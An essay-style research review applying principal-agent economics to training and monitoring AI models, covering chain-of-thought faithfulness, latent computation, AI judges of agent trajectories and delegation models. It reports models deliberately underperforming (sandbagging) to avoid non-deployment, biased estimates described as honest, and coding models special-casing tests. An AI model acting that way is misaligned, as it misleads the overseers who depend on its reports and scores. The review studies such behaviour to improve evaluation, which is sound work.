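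A rater with an incomplete view could ask the learner what happened, but an evaluator would then have to score the answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, any learner that performs robustly well under that scoring will predict the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly.

### Whether written reasoning states what drove the answer

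Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. To test this, researchers change something that should not affect the answer, check whether the answer changes, and search the reasoning for any mention of what they changed.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and another was an answer key obtained without permission. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. According to a judge model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4% for the answer key and 35.5% for a claim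 about the model's own earlier answer.

These figures depend heavily on how acknowledgment is judged. A second method, which combined keyword matching with three other judge models, gave 82.6% on the same cases and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported much lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model may explain the difference.

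Hints have also become less useful as a test because recent models often ignore them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used a bet, which models find harder to ignore. In each prompt, a user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A mirrored version swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so the estimates of a model that ignored the bet would favour the good cause about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured it about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

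Models with a similar bias described it very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 often wrote that they were taking the good cause into account, while Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet. In one run, where an estimate of 40 million or less would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 54 million through 52.6, 48 and 41 million to 36 million, while describing its estimate as honest. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models and warn against using the results to rank developers. A model with a low score may simply care less about the donation.

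A reader of that run could reasonably be suspicious, but 36 million is a defensible guess, and the run alone does not prove bias. The bias becomes clear only across many runs, with the bet pointing one way in some and the other way in the rest. A trainer can produce those runs whenever she likes.

Whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer is also a separate question from whether the reasoning mentions an influence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes two tests for that effect. Cutting the reasoning short shows whether the model needs it to reach the answer, and inserting an error shows whether a wrong step changes what follows.

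Even informative reasoning helps only a reader who can interpret it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. It distinguishes what an ideal reader could extract from what a limited one can, as Xu and colleagues distinguish Shannon information from usable information. Training on the reasoning text can also make it less informative, because a learner may raise its score by changing what it writes without changing what it does.

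### Activations that nobody reads

Models can do some computation that their written output does not show. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, made models answer immediately, but placed irrelevant text, such as a list of animals, between the question and the answer. The text was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them, yet it raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on simple tasks such as multiplying numbers or counting variables in code. The gain varied widely, and some kinds of filler made some models worse. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task. The tasks were artificial, and the experiment did not test whether a model could use this ability to hide real misbehaviour.

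The trainer still has access to the computation through the network's activations, which are the numbers it produces at each layer as it processes each token. She seldom stores them, but she can recompute them almost exactly from the model's weights and the full text. Baherwani and colleagues did this for an open model with 94 layers. From the 15th layer onwards, a simple classifier could predict the right answer from the activations more accurately when the model had a list of animals as filler than when it had no filler. They caution that the model may not use the information the classifier found. In one setting, the filler helped even when the model processed it without access to the question, so extra work on the problem cannot fully explain the benefit.

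Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, produce a verbal account of a model's internal computation at each token of its reasoning and train a classifier to find where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, write that a model's weights are also hard to interpret, since anyone who has them can read the values but cannot easily reconstruct the algorithm they implement.

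A trainer who has the model's weights but can't interpret its activations has a problem of evaluation. She observes the agent's actions, which are its tokens and tool calls. She can also obtain all the activations, which are further evidence about those actions, but she has no method for interpreting most of them. A customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights and can't recompute the activations, so for her they are unobserved.

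### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is a language model's closest equivalent to the repairman's hidden effort. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines it as "the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations". The log of a sandbagged run contains everything the model did, but not the better attempt it could have made.

In the notation of the previous section, the trainer sees *a* but does not know which alternatives *a*′ were within the learner's ability, so she cannot calculate the shortfall *L*(*a*,*s*). The repairman's principal, by contrast, knows what he is capable of but cannot see what he did. Sandbagging is a case of hidden information because the trainer cannot observe the learner's ability, though it may look like shirking.

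*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics, and that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse than it had without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In this case the log was enough to show that the model was underperforming on purpose, but only because the model wrote down its plan.

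Betley and colleagues found a milder, unprompted effect. In an exploratory experiment, they told agents to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted each agent's attempts before it stopped. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all made more attempts for recipients with higher stated liking from the model, with correlations of 0.62, 0.50 and 0.42 respectively.

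In one of these runs, Claude Opus 4.8 tried three times to pay The Humane League, an animal charity. It then stopped, reported the failures accurately and offered to keep trying. Nothing in that log looks wrong, and an observer could call three attempts low effort only after seeing how often the model tried for other recipients.

In a multiple-choice test, the answers alone can sometimes reveal sandbagging. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right, and would score 10 or less only about once in 7,000 tests. A score that low suggests that the test-taker knew many of the answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* borrows this idea from neuropsychologists, who use such tests to detect feigned impairment.

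The method failed on small language models. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to underperform, mostly favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A more capable model could also escape detection by dropping from 90% to 60% accuracy, which is still far above chance.

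Comparing runs is more promising. The trainer can give the same model the same task with and without a reason to hold back, or disturb its computation and see whether the score rises. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites an experiment that recovered hidden capability by injecting noise. An employer cannot make this comparison as cleanly, because an employee remembers the last test. Rewarding good results also works against sandbagging, but only if the model sometimes makes the better attempt, because policy-gradient training can only reinforce attempts the model actually makes.

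### What users receive after deployment

During training, the developer usually owns the model, the machine it runs on and the logs. Users of the finished product may see much less of what the model does. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, whose users could rate an answer without seeing the online content the model had read. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on such ratings. Gaps in what users see can therefore affect training even if the company has the complete log.

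Users may also not get a model's written reasoning, and the final answer is a poor substitute for it. In a rough keyword count, Young found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Asking for the reasoning does not always work. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that GPT-5, now an old model, gave the answer but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 test items meant to draw that reasoning out. The other five models never declined. GPT-5's score was so high partly because the category came from a close reading of its own responses.

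Providers of closed models often supply a summary instead of the raw reasoning, and a summary can distort the reasoning as well as shorten it. Betley and colleagues compared the two for Claude Opus 4.8 on the donation bet. The raw text was three to four times as long, and in it the model almost always claimed to be unbiased. According to some of the summaries, however, the bet had affected the estimate. Betley and colleagues think the summariser sometimes added a causal link that the model had not stated. The summaries described the model's behaviour more accurately than the raw text did, but were less accurate as records of what it had written.

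Similar gaps appear when one model delegates work to others. Rauba and colleagues point out that the supervising model usually receives its sub-agents' results, but not their reasoning or a full record of what they read. A developer who runs all the agents can merge their logs afterwards, but the combined record may be too long for the supervising model to read. A customer who hires agents from several companies may be unable to get the logs.

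## Choosing a pay scheme when the action is visible but its merit is unknown

A trainer with the complete log must still decide whether to reward the learner's actions or their results. An employer faces the same choice when she can watch an employee work but does not know what he should be working on. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, analysed this case to explain why a standard prediction about pay kept failing.

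In the body of theory that includes Holmström's repairman, pay that depends on results exposes a risk-averse agent to luck, so the principal should tie his pay less closely to results where luck matters more. In the version economists use most, the agent's share of each extra unit of output is 1/(1 + *rC*″σ²), where *r* is his aversion to risk, *C*″ is how fast the marginal cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the error in measuring his performance. The share should shrink as σ² grows. But many studies of real contracts find no such pattern, and some find that people in riskier settings get more of their pay from results.

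### Canada and Armenia

Prendergast imagines a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so head office makes most of the decisions there, monitors what the project manager does, and pays him a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so head office could check whether the manager there was busy, but not whether he was doing the right things. It therefore leaves most decisions to him and ties his pay to the project's profit.

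The standard theory predicts the opposite, because profit is a noisier measure of a manager's performance in Armenia. But the company has no better measure there, since it can't judge the manager's decisions directly.

### The two-task model

In the simplest version of the model, the agent works on one of two tasks. His output is *p* + *e*, where *p* is the return of the task he chooses and *e* is his effort. Effort has a cost, and *G* is the gain from the best level of effort after subtracting that cost. The two tasks' returns are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The agent knows both returns, but the principal knows only the distribution, so the tasks look identical to her. The agent also enjoys one of the tasks, and this enjoyment is worth a small amount *B* to him. The principal doesn't know which task he enjoys, and it is equally likely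 to be the better or the worse one.

The principal can pay *m*_e to see which task the agent is doing and how hard he is working. Measuring his output costs more, *m*_y. Both parties are risk-neutral, so the model leaves out the standard trade-off between incentives and insurance. The agent signs before he learns the returns, so the principal can charge him in advance for whatever he expects to gain, and she therefore prefers the contract with the largest total surplus.

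If the agent had no favourite, the principal could simply reimburse his effort. He would have no reason to avoid the better task, and she would get the full benefit of his knowledge for *m*_e. Even a slight preference spoils this arrangement. An agent whose pay depends only on effort does the task he enjoys, and its return is 0 on average. The surplus is

*G* + *B* − *m*_e.

If she instead pays him one unit for each unit of output, he chooses the task with the higher return. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. Here the average is 0 in expectation and the expected distance is 2σ/√π, so the better task returns σ/√π on average. He now gets his favourite only half the time, and the surplus is

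*G* + σ/√π + *B*/2 − *m*_y.

Output pay is better when

σ/√π > (*m*_y − *m*_e) + *B*/2.

The left side is the value of choosing the right task. The right side is the extra cost of measuring output plus the enjoyment the agent gives up. The formula treats *B* as too small to change which task is best.

Suppose *B* is 0.2 and output costs 0.3 more to measure than effort, so the right side is 0.4. At σ = 0.5 the left side is about 0.28, and the principal should pay for effort. At σ = 1 it is about 0.56, and she should pay for output. The two sides are equal at σ ≈ 0.71. She can see the agent's task and effort equally well above and below that value, but a wrong choice of task costs her more as σ rises.

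### More tasks and intermediate options

With more tasks to choose from, the best one is likely to be further above average, so output pay becomes attractive at lower levels of uncertainty. For three tasks, the expected return of the best one is 3σ/(2√π). With the same costs as before, output pay becomes the better scheme at σ ≈ 0.51 for three tasks and at about 0.31 for ten. Prendergast treats the number of tasks as a measure of a job's complexity and predicts more output pay in complex jobs. Earlier theory predicted less, because complex jobs have many aspects that are hard to measure, and paying for the measurable ones leads workers to neglect the rest.

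The tasks may also look different to the principal. In a second example, each return is spread evenly over a range of width 2*x*, but one task's range is higher by Δ. If she pays for effort, she should assign the task with the higher range. Paying for output instead raises the expected return by (2*x* − Δ)³/(24*x*²) when Δ is less than 2*x*. Once Δ reaches 2*x*, the gain is zero because the higher task is certain to be better. With Δ = 0.5 and the same cost difference of 0.3, measuring output is not worthwhile at *x* = 1, where the gain is 0.14, but is worthwhile at *x* = 2, where it is 0.45.

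With three tasks and moderate uncertainty, the principal may do best with an intermediate scheme, in which she forbids the least promising task, lets the agent choose between the other two, and still pays for effort. She can also ask him for advice. In one version, he names two tasks, his favourite and the one he thinks best for her, and she picks one at random. This makes paying for effort more attractive, but paying for output is still better when uncertainty is high enough.

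### How good the principal's judgement has to be

In these examples, the principal either knows nothing about which task is better or knows only that one has the higher average. The following variation, which is not in Prendergast's paper, gives her a separate estimate of each task's return. The estimates have a correlation of ρ with the true returns. She pays for effort and assigns the task with the higher estimate, which returns ρσ/√π on average. The agent gets his favourite half the time under either scheme, so *B* cancels out. Output pay is better when

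(1 − ρ)σ/√π > *m*_y − *m*_e.

At σ = 1, with the same cost difference of 0.3, the figures are:

| Correlation ρ | How often she picks the better task | Average return from assigning it | Average return under output pay, minus the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 0.47 | 66% | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 77% | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.56 | 0.26 |

The principal sees the action perfectly in every row, and only her ability to evaluate it changes. If she has no idea which task is better, she should still pay for output. The switch to telling the agent what to do comes near ρ = 0.47, where she can pick the better task about two times in three and the two schemes do equally well.

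The principal needs better judgement when the stakes are higher. At σ = 2, assigning the task is worthwhile only if she has a correlation of at least about 0.73. At σ = 0.5, even a principal with no judgement should not pay for output, because measuring the results costs more than the right choice is worth.

Prendergast derives a similar formula for the case where the agent's favourite task is the best one with probability ρ. Output pay is then better only if (1 − ρ)σ/√π exceeds (*m*_y − *m*_e) + *B*/2. A principal can therefore rely on effort pay if she is a good judge of the work, or if the agent tends to share her preferences.

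### When results are easy to distort

Prendergast stresses that his conclusion depends on a reliable measure of output. The cost *m*_y stands for any loss that output pay causes, such as the time an agent spends making his figures look better. If this loss is the same in Canada and Armenia, it only raises the level of uncertainty at which output pay becomes worthwhile. But agents may find it easier to distort the figures where the principal knows less. A surgeon whose pay depends on his patients' death rate may avoid risky patients. His colleagues would probably notice this in appendectomies, but they might miss it in experimental surgery, where they have fewer standard guidelines to compare him against.

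To model this, Prendergast lets the effect of effort on measured output vary by a random factor that only the agent knows. If the factor has variance *v*, the principal does best to cut the incentive to 1/(1 + *v*) of its full strength. The net gain from effort then falls from 1/2 to 1/(2(1 + *v*)). He also lets *v* grow with the uncertainty of the setting, with *v* = *v*₀ + *k*σ². If *k* is large and output is cheaper to measure than effort, the principal can do best by paying for output in stable settings and for effort in uncertain ones, which reverses his earlier result.

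In this formula, however, distortion reduces only the gain from effort, so the loss from it can never exceed 1/2. The value of choosing the right task keeps growing with σ, so output pay eventually becomes the better scheme again. For example, if *B* = 0.2, *v*₀ = 0, *k* = 100, and output costs 0.2 less to measure than effort, the principal should pay for output at σ = 0.05, for effort at σ = 0.2, and for output again at σ = 1.

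The surgeon's case is worse than the formula implies, because he distorts his figures by choosing the wrong patients. The incentive meant to improve the agent's choice of task makes it worse, and the loss can grow with the stakes. A coding model does the same thing when it special-cases the tests instead of fixing the bug.

### Combining the two kinds of pay

Raith (2008), in *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, studies an agent who knows more than the principal about the consequences of his actions. Pay based on inputs exposes the agent to the least risk, but only pay based on output encourages him to use his knowledge efficiently. Raith finds that combining the two is generally best.

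A simpler calculation than Raith's shows how the balance might shift. Suppose each unit of effort is worth θ. The agent knows θ, and the principal has an estimate that leaves a variance of *V*. She puts a weight of β on output and pays for effort at 1 − β times her estimate. If effort costs the agent half its square, he will exert (1 − β) × her estimate + β × θ. Effort in the wrong amounts then costs ½(1 − β)²*V* on average. Suppose also that luck in his output pay costs him ½*R*β², and ignore any other risk he bears. The total loss is smallest at

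β = *V*/(*V* + *R*).

If *V* and *R* are both 1, the weight on output is 0.5. If the principal obtains an estimate that correlates 0.9 with θ, *V* falls to 0.19 and the weight on output falls to 0.16. As the principal's estimate improves, the reward shifts gradually from output to actions.

The rewards for coding models described earlier are mixtures of this kind, because they combine test results with small penalties for certain recorded actions. A learner has no income to protect, so in training *R* would have to represent something else, such as the extra attempts needed when results are noisy.

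### Evidence from executives, farms and franchises

Prendergast collected studies of how pay varies with risk. Most of the studies of executives measured risk by how much the company's returns fluctuated, and incentives by the share of the company the executive held. For sharecroppers, who farm someone else's land, the incentive is the share of the crop they keep. The studies of shops and restaurants compared franchises, whose owners depend heavily on their own results, with company-owned outlets, whose managers have weaker incentives.

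| Setting | Riskier settings have more pay for results | No significant relationship | Riskier settings have less pay for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 studies | 5 studies | 3 studies |
| Sharecroppers | 3 studies | None | None |
| Franchising | 3 studies | 2 studies | None |

This is poor support for the standard prediction, but it does not establish that delegation is the explanation. Rao's 1971 study of farms in Andhra Pradesh, India, comes closer. Tobacco yields were much less certain than rice yields, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent, which let them keep everything they grew beyond it. Rao's explanation was that tobacco farmers had more decisions to make. They could adjust how much land they planted as prices changed, whereas rice land was usually unsuitable for anything else.

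Evidence from franchising also fits the idea that risk affects pay mainly through the decision to delegate. Eight studies found that companies were more likely to franchise outlets that were hard to monitor, for example because they were far from headquarters. Lafontaine's 1992 study found more franchising in riskier sectors but, among outlets that were already franchises, no significant relationship between risk and the royalty rate. For executives, Prendergast suggests that the results are mixed because boards seldom constrain chief executives, so boards vary little in how much they delegate.

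Later studies measured delegation directly. DeVaro and Kurtulus (2011), in *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and The Delegation of Worker Authority*, used a 1998 survey of British workplaces. They found that workers with more authority had more incentive pay, and that workers in riskier settings had more authority. Their main prediction from the theory was that controlling for authority would strengthen the evidence for the standard trade-off, and it did.

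But Prasad and DeVaro (2013), in *The Relationship Between Delegation and Incentives Across Occupations*, found that this average hides two opposite patterns. They also used British data, but separated professional, technical and scientific jobs from all others. More delegation went with less incentive pay in these complex jobs, and with more in the simpler ones. They explain this with a model in which a single performance measure has to guide both the choice of task and the amount of effort. The finding fits poorly with Prendergast's prediction about complexity, and the work developers now give to AI agents looks more like the complex jobs. None of these studies measured how well the principal could judge the agent's choices, so they test the two-task model more directly than the variation with ρ.

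In markets for credence goods, such as car repairs, a customer may see the treatment without knowing whether she needed it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe an experiment in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists. Fifty recommended treatment, and dentists did so more often when the patient appeared to be of lower socio-economic status. In another study, more than half the repairs mechanics made during undercover visits were unnecessary. Letting the customer see the work can change only the kind of fraud. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that if the customer cannot see which repair she got, a dishonest mechanic will do the cheap one and charge for the expensive one. If she can see it, he may do the expensive repair even when she doesn't need it. Paying for a working car would not prevent this, since the car works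 after either repair. The remedy discussed earlier, an equal markup on both repairs, corresponds to setting *B* to zero in the two-task model.

### An agent who does not know the best task

Prendergast's agent already knows which task is better, so output pay gives the principal the benefit of his knowledge immediately. A learner may have to find out by trying both. Let *r* be the correlation between the learner's own estimates and the true returns. Rewarding results is then better than assigning the task when

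(*r* − ρ)σ/√π > *m*_y − *m*_e.

Prendergast's assumption amounts to *r* = 1. At σ = 1, with a cost difference of 0.3 and a trainer whose judgement has ρ = 0.2, the learner needs an *r* of at least 0.73. If it starts with no knowledge and the luck in each result has a standard deviation of 3, it must try each task 11 times to reach that level. This calculation leaves out the cost of the attempts.

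The trainer's log also records those attempts and their results, so she can use them to improve her own estimates. If neither party knew anything at the start, the learner has no private knowledge to draw on under output pay. A reward for results can still train it, but Prendergast's argument is not a reason to prefer this to having the trainer study the results and assign the task. His model fits better if the learner brings useful knowledge from earlier training. For example, a language model that has seen far more code than its trainer may be better at predicting which repair will work.

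Economists have also considered agents who have to acquire their knowledge. *The Economics of Wild Goose Chases* lists seven studies in which workers received less performance pay where their supervisors had more authority. It suggests that workers with more freedom may receive more performance pay because they are better informed than their superiors, as in Prendergast's model, or because they need an incentive to become better informed. The second explanation is closer to the situation of a learner that has to explore.

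*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) reverses Prendergast's assumption. The principal knows how actions change the state of the world, while the agent acts on a different and possibly mistaken model. She estimates his model with Bayesian learning, then calculates the lowest payments that will get him to act as she wants. A trainer with the principal's knowledge could simply assign the best action, so the difficult case for training is one in which neither side knows the best action beforehand.

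The principal may also be wrong about what the agent wants. Prendergast's principal does not know which task the agent prefers, but she knows the preference is small. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that classic models of delegation are unrealistic for AI systems because they assume the principal knows the agent's bias. In its model, the principal is uncertain about both the system's alignment and its ability when she decides whether to delegate at all.

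### Agents who are cleverer than their principals

In Prendergast's model, the agent knows more than the principal but does not reason better, and the principal knows every task the agent could choose. Economists and AI researchers have debated whether such models help us understand AI systems that can think of things their principals cannot.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson responded to the fear that delegating to more capable AI systems would go so badly that people would end up worse off. He pointed out that economic models of delegation usually predict modest losses, even though they typically assume that agents reason perfectly. As an example, he said it is far from obvious that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would do worse with cleverer ones. He thought that anyone who expected AI to be radically different should have to argue for it.

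Carlier and Davidson replied that the models can't settle the matter because the principals in them usually reason perfectly too. In one of the two exceptions they found, either party can be the one with limited rationality. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that most questions about limited rationality in this field naturally concern the agent's, such as that of a consumer dealing with a sophisticated firm. Carlier and Davidson also warned that conclusions depend heavily on the details of each model, so a result from one may not hold in another.

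Daniel Garrett, another economist they consulted, considered a principal who does not know all the agent's options. Suppose she rewards a reduction in carbon dioxide and believes that capturing and storing the gas is the only way to achieve it. If the agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also work but would kill everyone, her reward gives him an incentive to use it. Garrett suggested that economists pay little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so directly. He added that readers should not take the economics literature as ruling them out.

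One reply to Carlier and Davidson was that ordinary employers must often be unaware of what their employees could do. If models without this unawareness explained real workplaces badly, economists would have had good reason to add it. Carlier and Davidson answered that models with unaware principals exist but teach little, because their results follow almost directly from their assumptions. Another reader pointed out that the post did not describe their literature search, so others could not check whether they had missed relevant papers.

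The reply about employers gives fair reason to expect that people can manage some unawareness, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that can find many more unexpected options than any employee. Hanson's young monarch may well benefit from a cleverer adviser, though this depends partly on whether the monarch can recognise a good result.

Garrett's example also limits the case for output pay. A principal who doesn't know which of several acceptable actions is best has a reason to reward results. If she suspects that some unknown action would produce a good measurement and a terrible outcome, she has a reason to restrict the agent to actions she has approved. Suppose that rewarding results leads to such an action with probability *q*, at a cost of *H*, and that assigning the task avoids it. For an agent who knows the true returns, output pay is then better only when

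(1 − ρ)σ/√π > (*m*_y − *m*_e) + *qH*.

With σ = 1, ρ = 0.2 and the usual cost difference of 0.3, *qH* must stay below about 0.15. If the harmful action causes a loss of 100, a 0.2% chance of it is enough to make assigning the task the better choice.

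## How accurately recorded trajectories can be judged

The better a trainer can judge actions, the more she can rely on rewarding them. She usually has an AI model judge them, because few trainers can pay people to read every log. During 2026, several research groups tested AI judges on trajectories that people had already labelled or that contained known faults. The judges they tested are at least a generation behind the best models of December 2026, so current models would probably score somewhat higher.

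### Whole computer-use trajectories

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 166 hours of recordings of people working on Windows, macOS and Linux. Each of the test's 1,373 items pairs an instruction with a recording, stored as screenshots and logged actions, and the judge must decide whether the recording satisfies the instruction. The median recording has 121 steps.

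The test required failures that look like successes, so annotators wrote instructions in closely related pairs and recorded themselves carrying out both. Swapping the recordings matches each instruction with competent work on the wrong task. In one case, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the annotator draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it exactly as requested.

To find the hard items, Lù and colleagues collected 24 verdicts on each one from three open models. The 528 items with at most 18 correct verdicts form the hard set. They score judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so that a judge who always gives the same verdict gets 50%. These are some of the results on the hard set:

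| Judge | How it read the record | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Searched it with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Received it whole | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Searched it with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Received it whole | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Searched it with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
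| Qwen 3.6 27B | Searched it with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Received it whole | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Models scored much higher on the 683 easier items. GPT-5.5 with tools scored 92.6%, and Qwen 3.6 27B scored 96.0% when given the whole record.

GPT-5.5 improved by 12 points when it could search the record, even though it then opened only about 12 screenshots per trajectory. By the measure of usable information described earlier, its verdicts on an even mix of successes and failures would carry about 0.11 bits per trajectory when it received the whole record and 0.31 bits when it searched. Lù and colleagues note that the two set-ups differ in more than the tools. They also shrank the screenshots for judges that received everything at once, so part of the gain may come from sharper pictures. Tools made Qwen 3.6 27B worse, and different tool software lowered its score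 by another 19 points.

Judges still needed the record. A judge given the instruction and only the final screenshot scored 49.1%, no better than chance. One given the list of actions without screenshots scored 57.7%.

Judges were worst at naming harmful side effects, where the person did the requested job but also did something damaging or risky. GPT-5.5 identified 24% of these cases and Claude Opus 4.7 identified 12%. A judge got credit only if it rejected the run and named the right type of failure, so it may have rejected some of the remaining runs for a different reason. But Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a run in which someone posted a project update to the wrong Slack channel.

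People also found the recordings hard to judge. The annotators made 850 recordings, each an attempt to follow a known instruction. After the earlier checks, 462 of these candidate successes were still in question. Lù and colleagues kept 135 and dropped the other 327, or 38% of all the recordings, because the reviewers' concerns could not be resolved. Some of the dropped recordings probably did contain mistakes, so 38% is not the reviewers' error rate. But careful people were often left unsure by a complete recording, even though review took more than three hours per recording. Lù and colleagues did not measure how often independent annotators agreed, so nobody knows how well a person would score on this test.

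### Single steps

A trainer who wants to reward the method needs a score for each step. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 trajectories from five models on tasks such as answering questions, searching the web and serving customers. Experts labelled all 8,509 steps: +1 for a step that helped, 0 for one that was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 for one that was wrong or harmful. After an error, later steps that depended on it also counted as −1 until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated.

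Two experts labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could see labels suggested by three models, which may have raised their agreement. A separate group relabelled 100 of the trajectories without suggestions and matched the final labels on 84% of steps.

The best of 20 judges was Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning on. It matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but found the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of trajectories. On the same measures, GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 71.0% and 57.5%, and the best open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, scored 68.5% and 52.0%.

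These trajectories are short, averaging about 8.5 labelled steps. On the longest quarter of trajectories in each group of tasks, the judges' accuracy on steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points, depending on the judge. The trainer most needs to know where a run first went wrong, and the judges' accuracy in finding that first error fell more, by 10.8 to 21.7 points.

The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined in detail were too generous and had the most difficulty judging neutral steps. Whether a search was worth making often depends on how the agent later uses the results, so it may be impossible to tell from the step alone.

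Step scores this imperfect can still be useful. In one experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking selected one of eight attempts at each research question. It selected a correct attempt 56.6% of the time when it judged only overall success, and 64.2% of the time when it also used its step scores to choose among the attempts it had rated successful. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on much longer runs, some with hundreds of steps. It divided each of 305 computer tasks into subgoals, about nine per task, that the agent had to complete in order. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. This took them 5 to 20 hours per task.

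The table compares GPT-5.6-Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, with a second person who labelled the same steps independently. The scores are macro-F1, which weights each possible answer equally, so a judge cannot score well by always giving the more common answer.

| Question about a step | Second person | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
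| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The model was almost as good as a person at telling what the agent was trying to do and whether it had finished, but much worse at telling whether a step had helped. A trainer could therefore use the model with some confidence to reward completed subgoals, but with less confidence to reward progress at each step.

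Wang and colleagues suspect that these two questions are more subjective. For example, a menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu, and people could disagree about whether an edit that adds both a feature and a bug counts as progress. But the two people agreed well on both questions, so subjectivity can explain only part of the gap. More reasoning did not help with feasibility either. The model's score fell from 67.5 with no reasoning to 61.9 with the most, as it became less likely to call a subgoal infeasible. People judged 15.3% of cases infeasible, while the model at its highest reasoning setting judged only 5.1% infeasible.

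Trainers will use such judges anyway because they cost far less than human labelling. The human labels took more than 5,000 hours of work, while running GPT-5.6-Sol over the whole set cost about $250.

### A case where the judge needed to see more

In these tests, judges had the full record and still made mistakes. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) studied a case where the judge was limited mainly by what it could see. A simulated support agent handles refund requests by a written procedure: identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, refund or escalate, and reply. Mohammadi generated 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one inserted fault. Four of the six types of fault leave the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent may refund the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible.

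The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small and fairly old model. When it was given only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in those four types. Each faulty run was paired with a correct run that had exactly the same reply, and the judge flagged the correct runs just as often, so Mohammadi's measure, the rate for faulty runs minus the rate for their correct pairs, was zero. When the same model was given every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

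The task was also easy to evaluate because a run had only about six steps and the judge could compare each one with a written procedure. The principal in Holmström's model likewise knows what the agent should do, and lacks only the ability to observe what he does.

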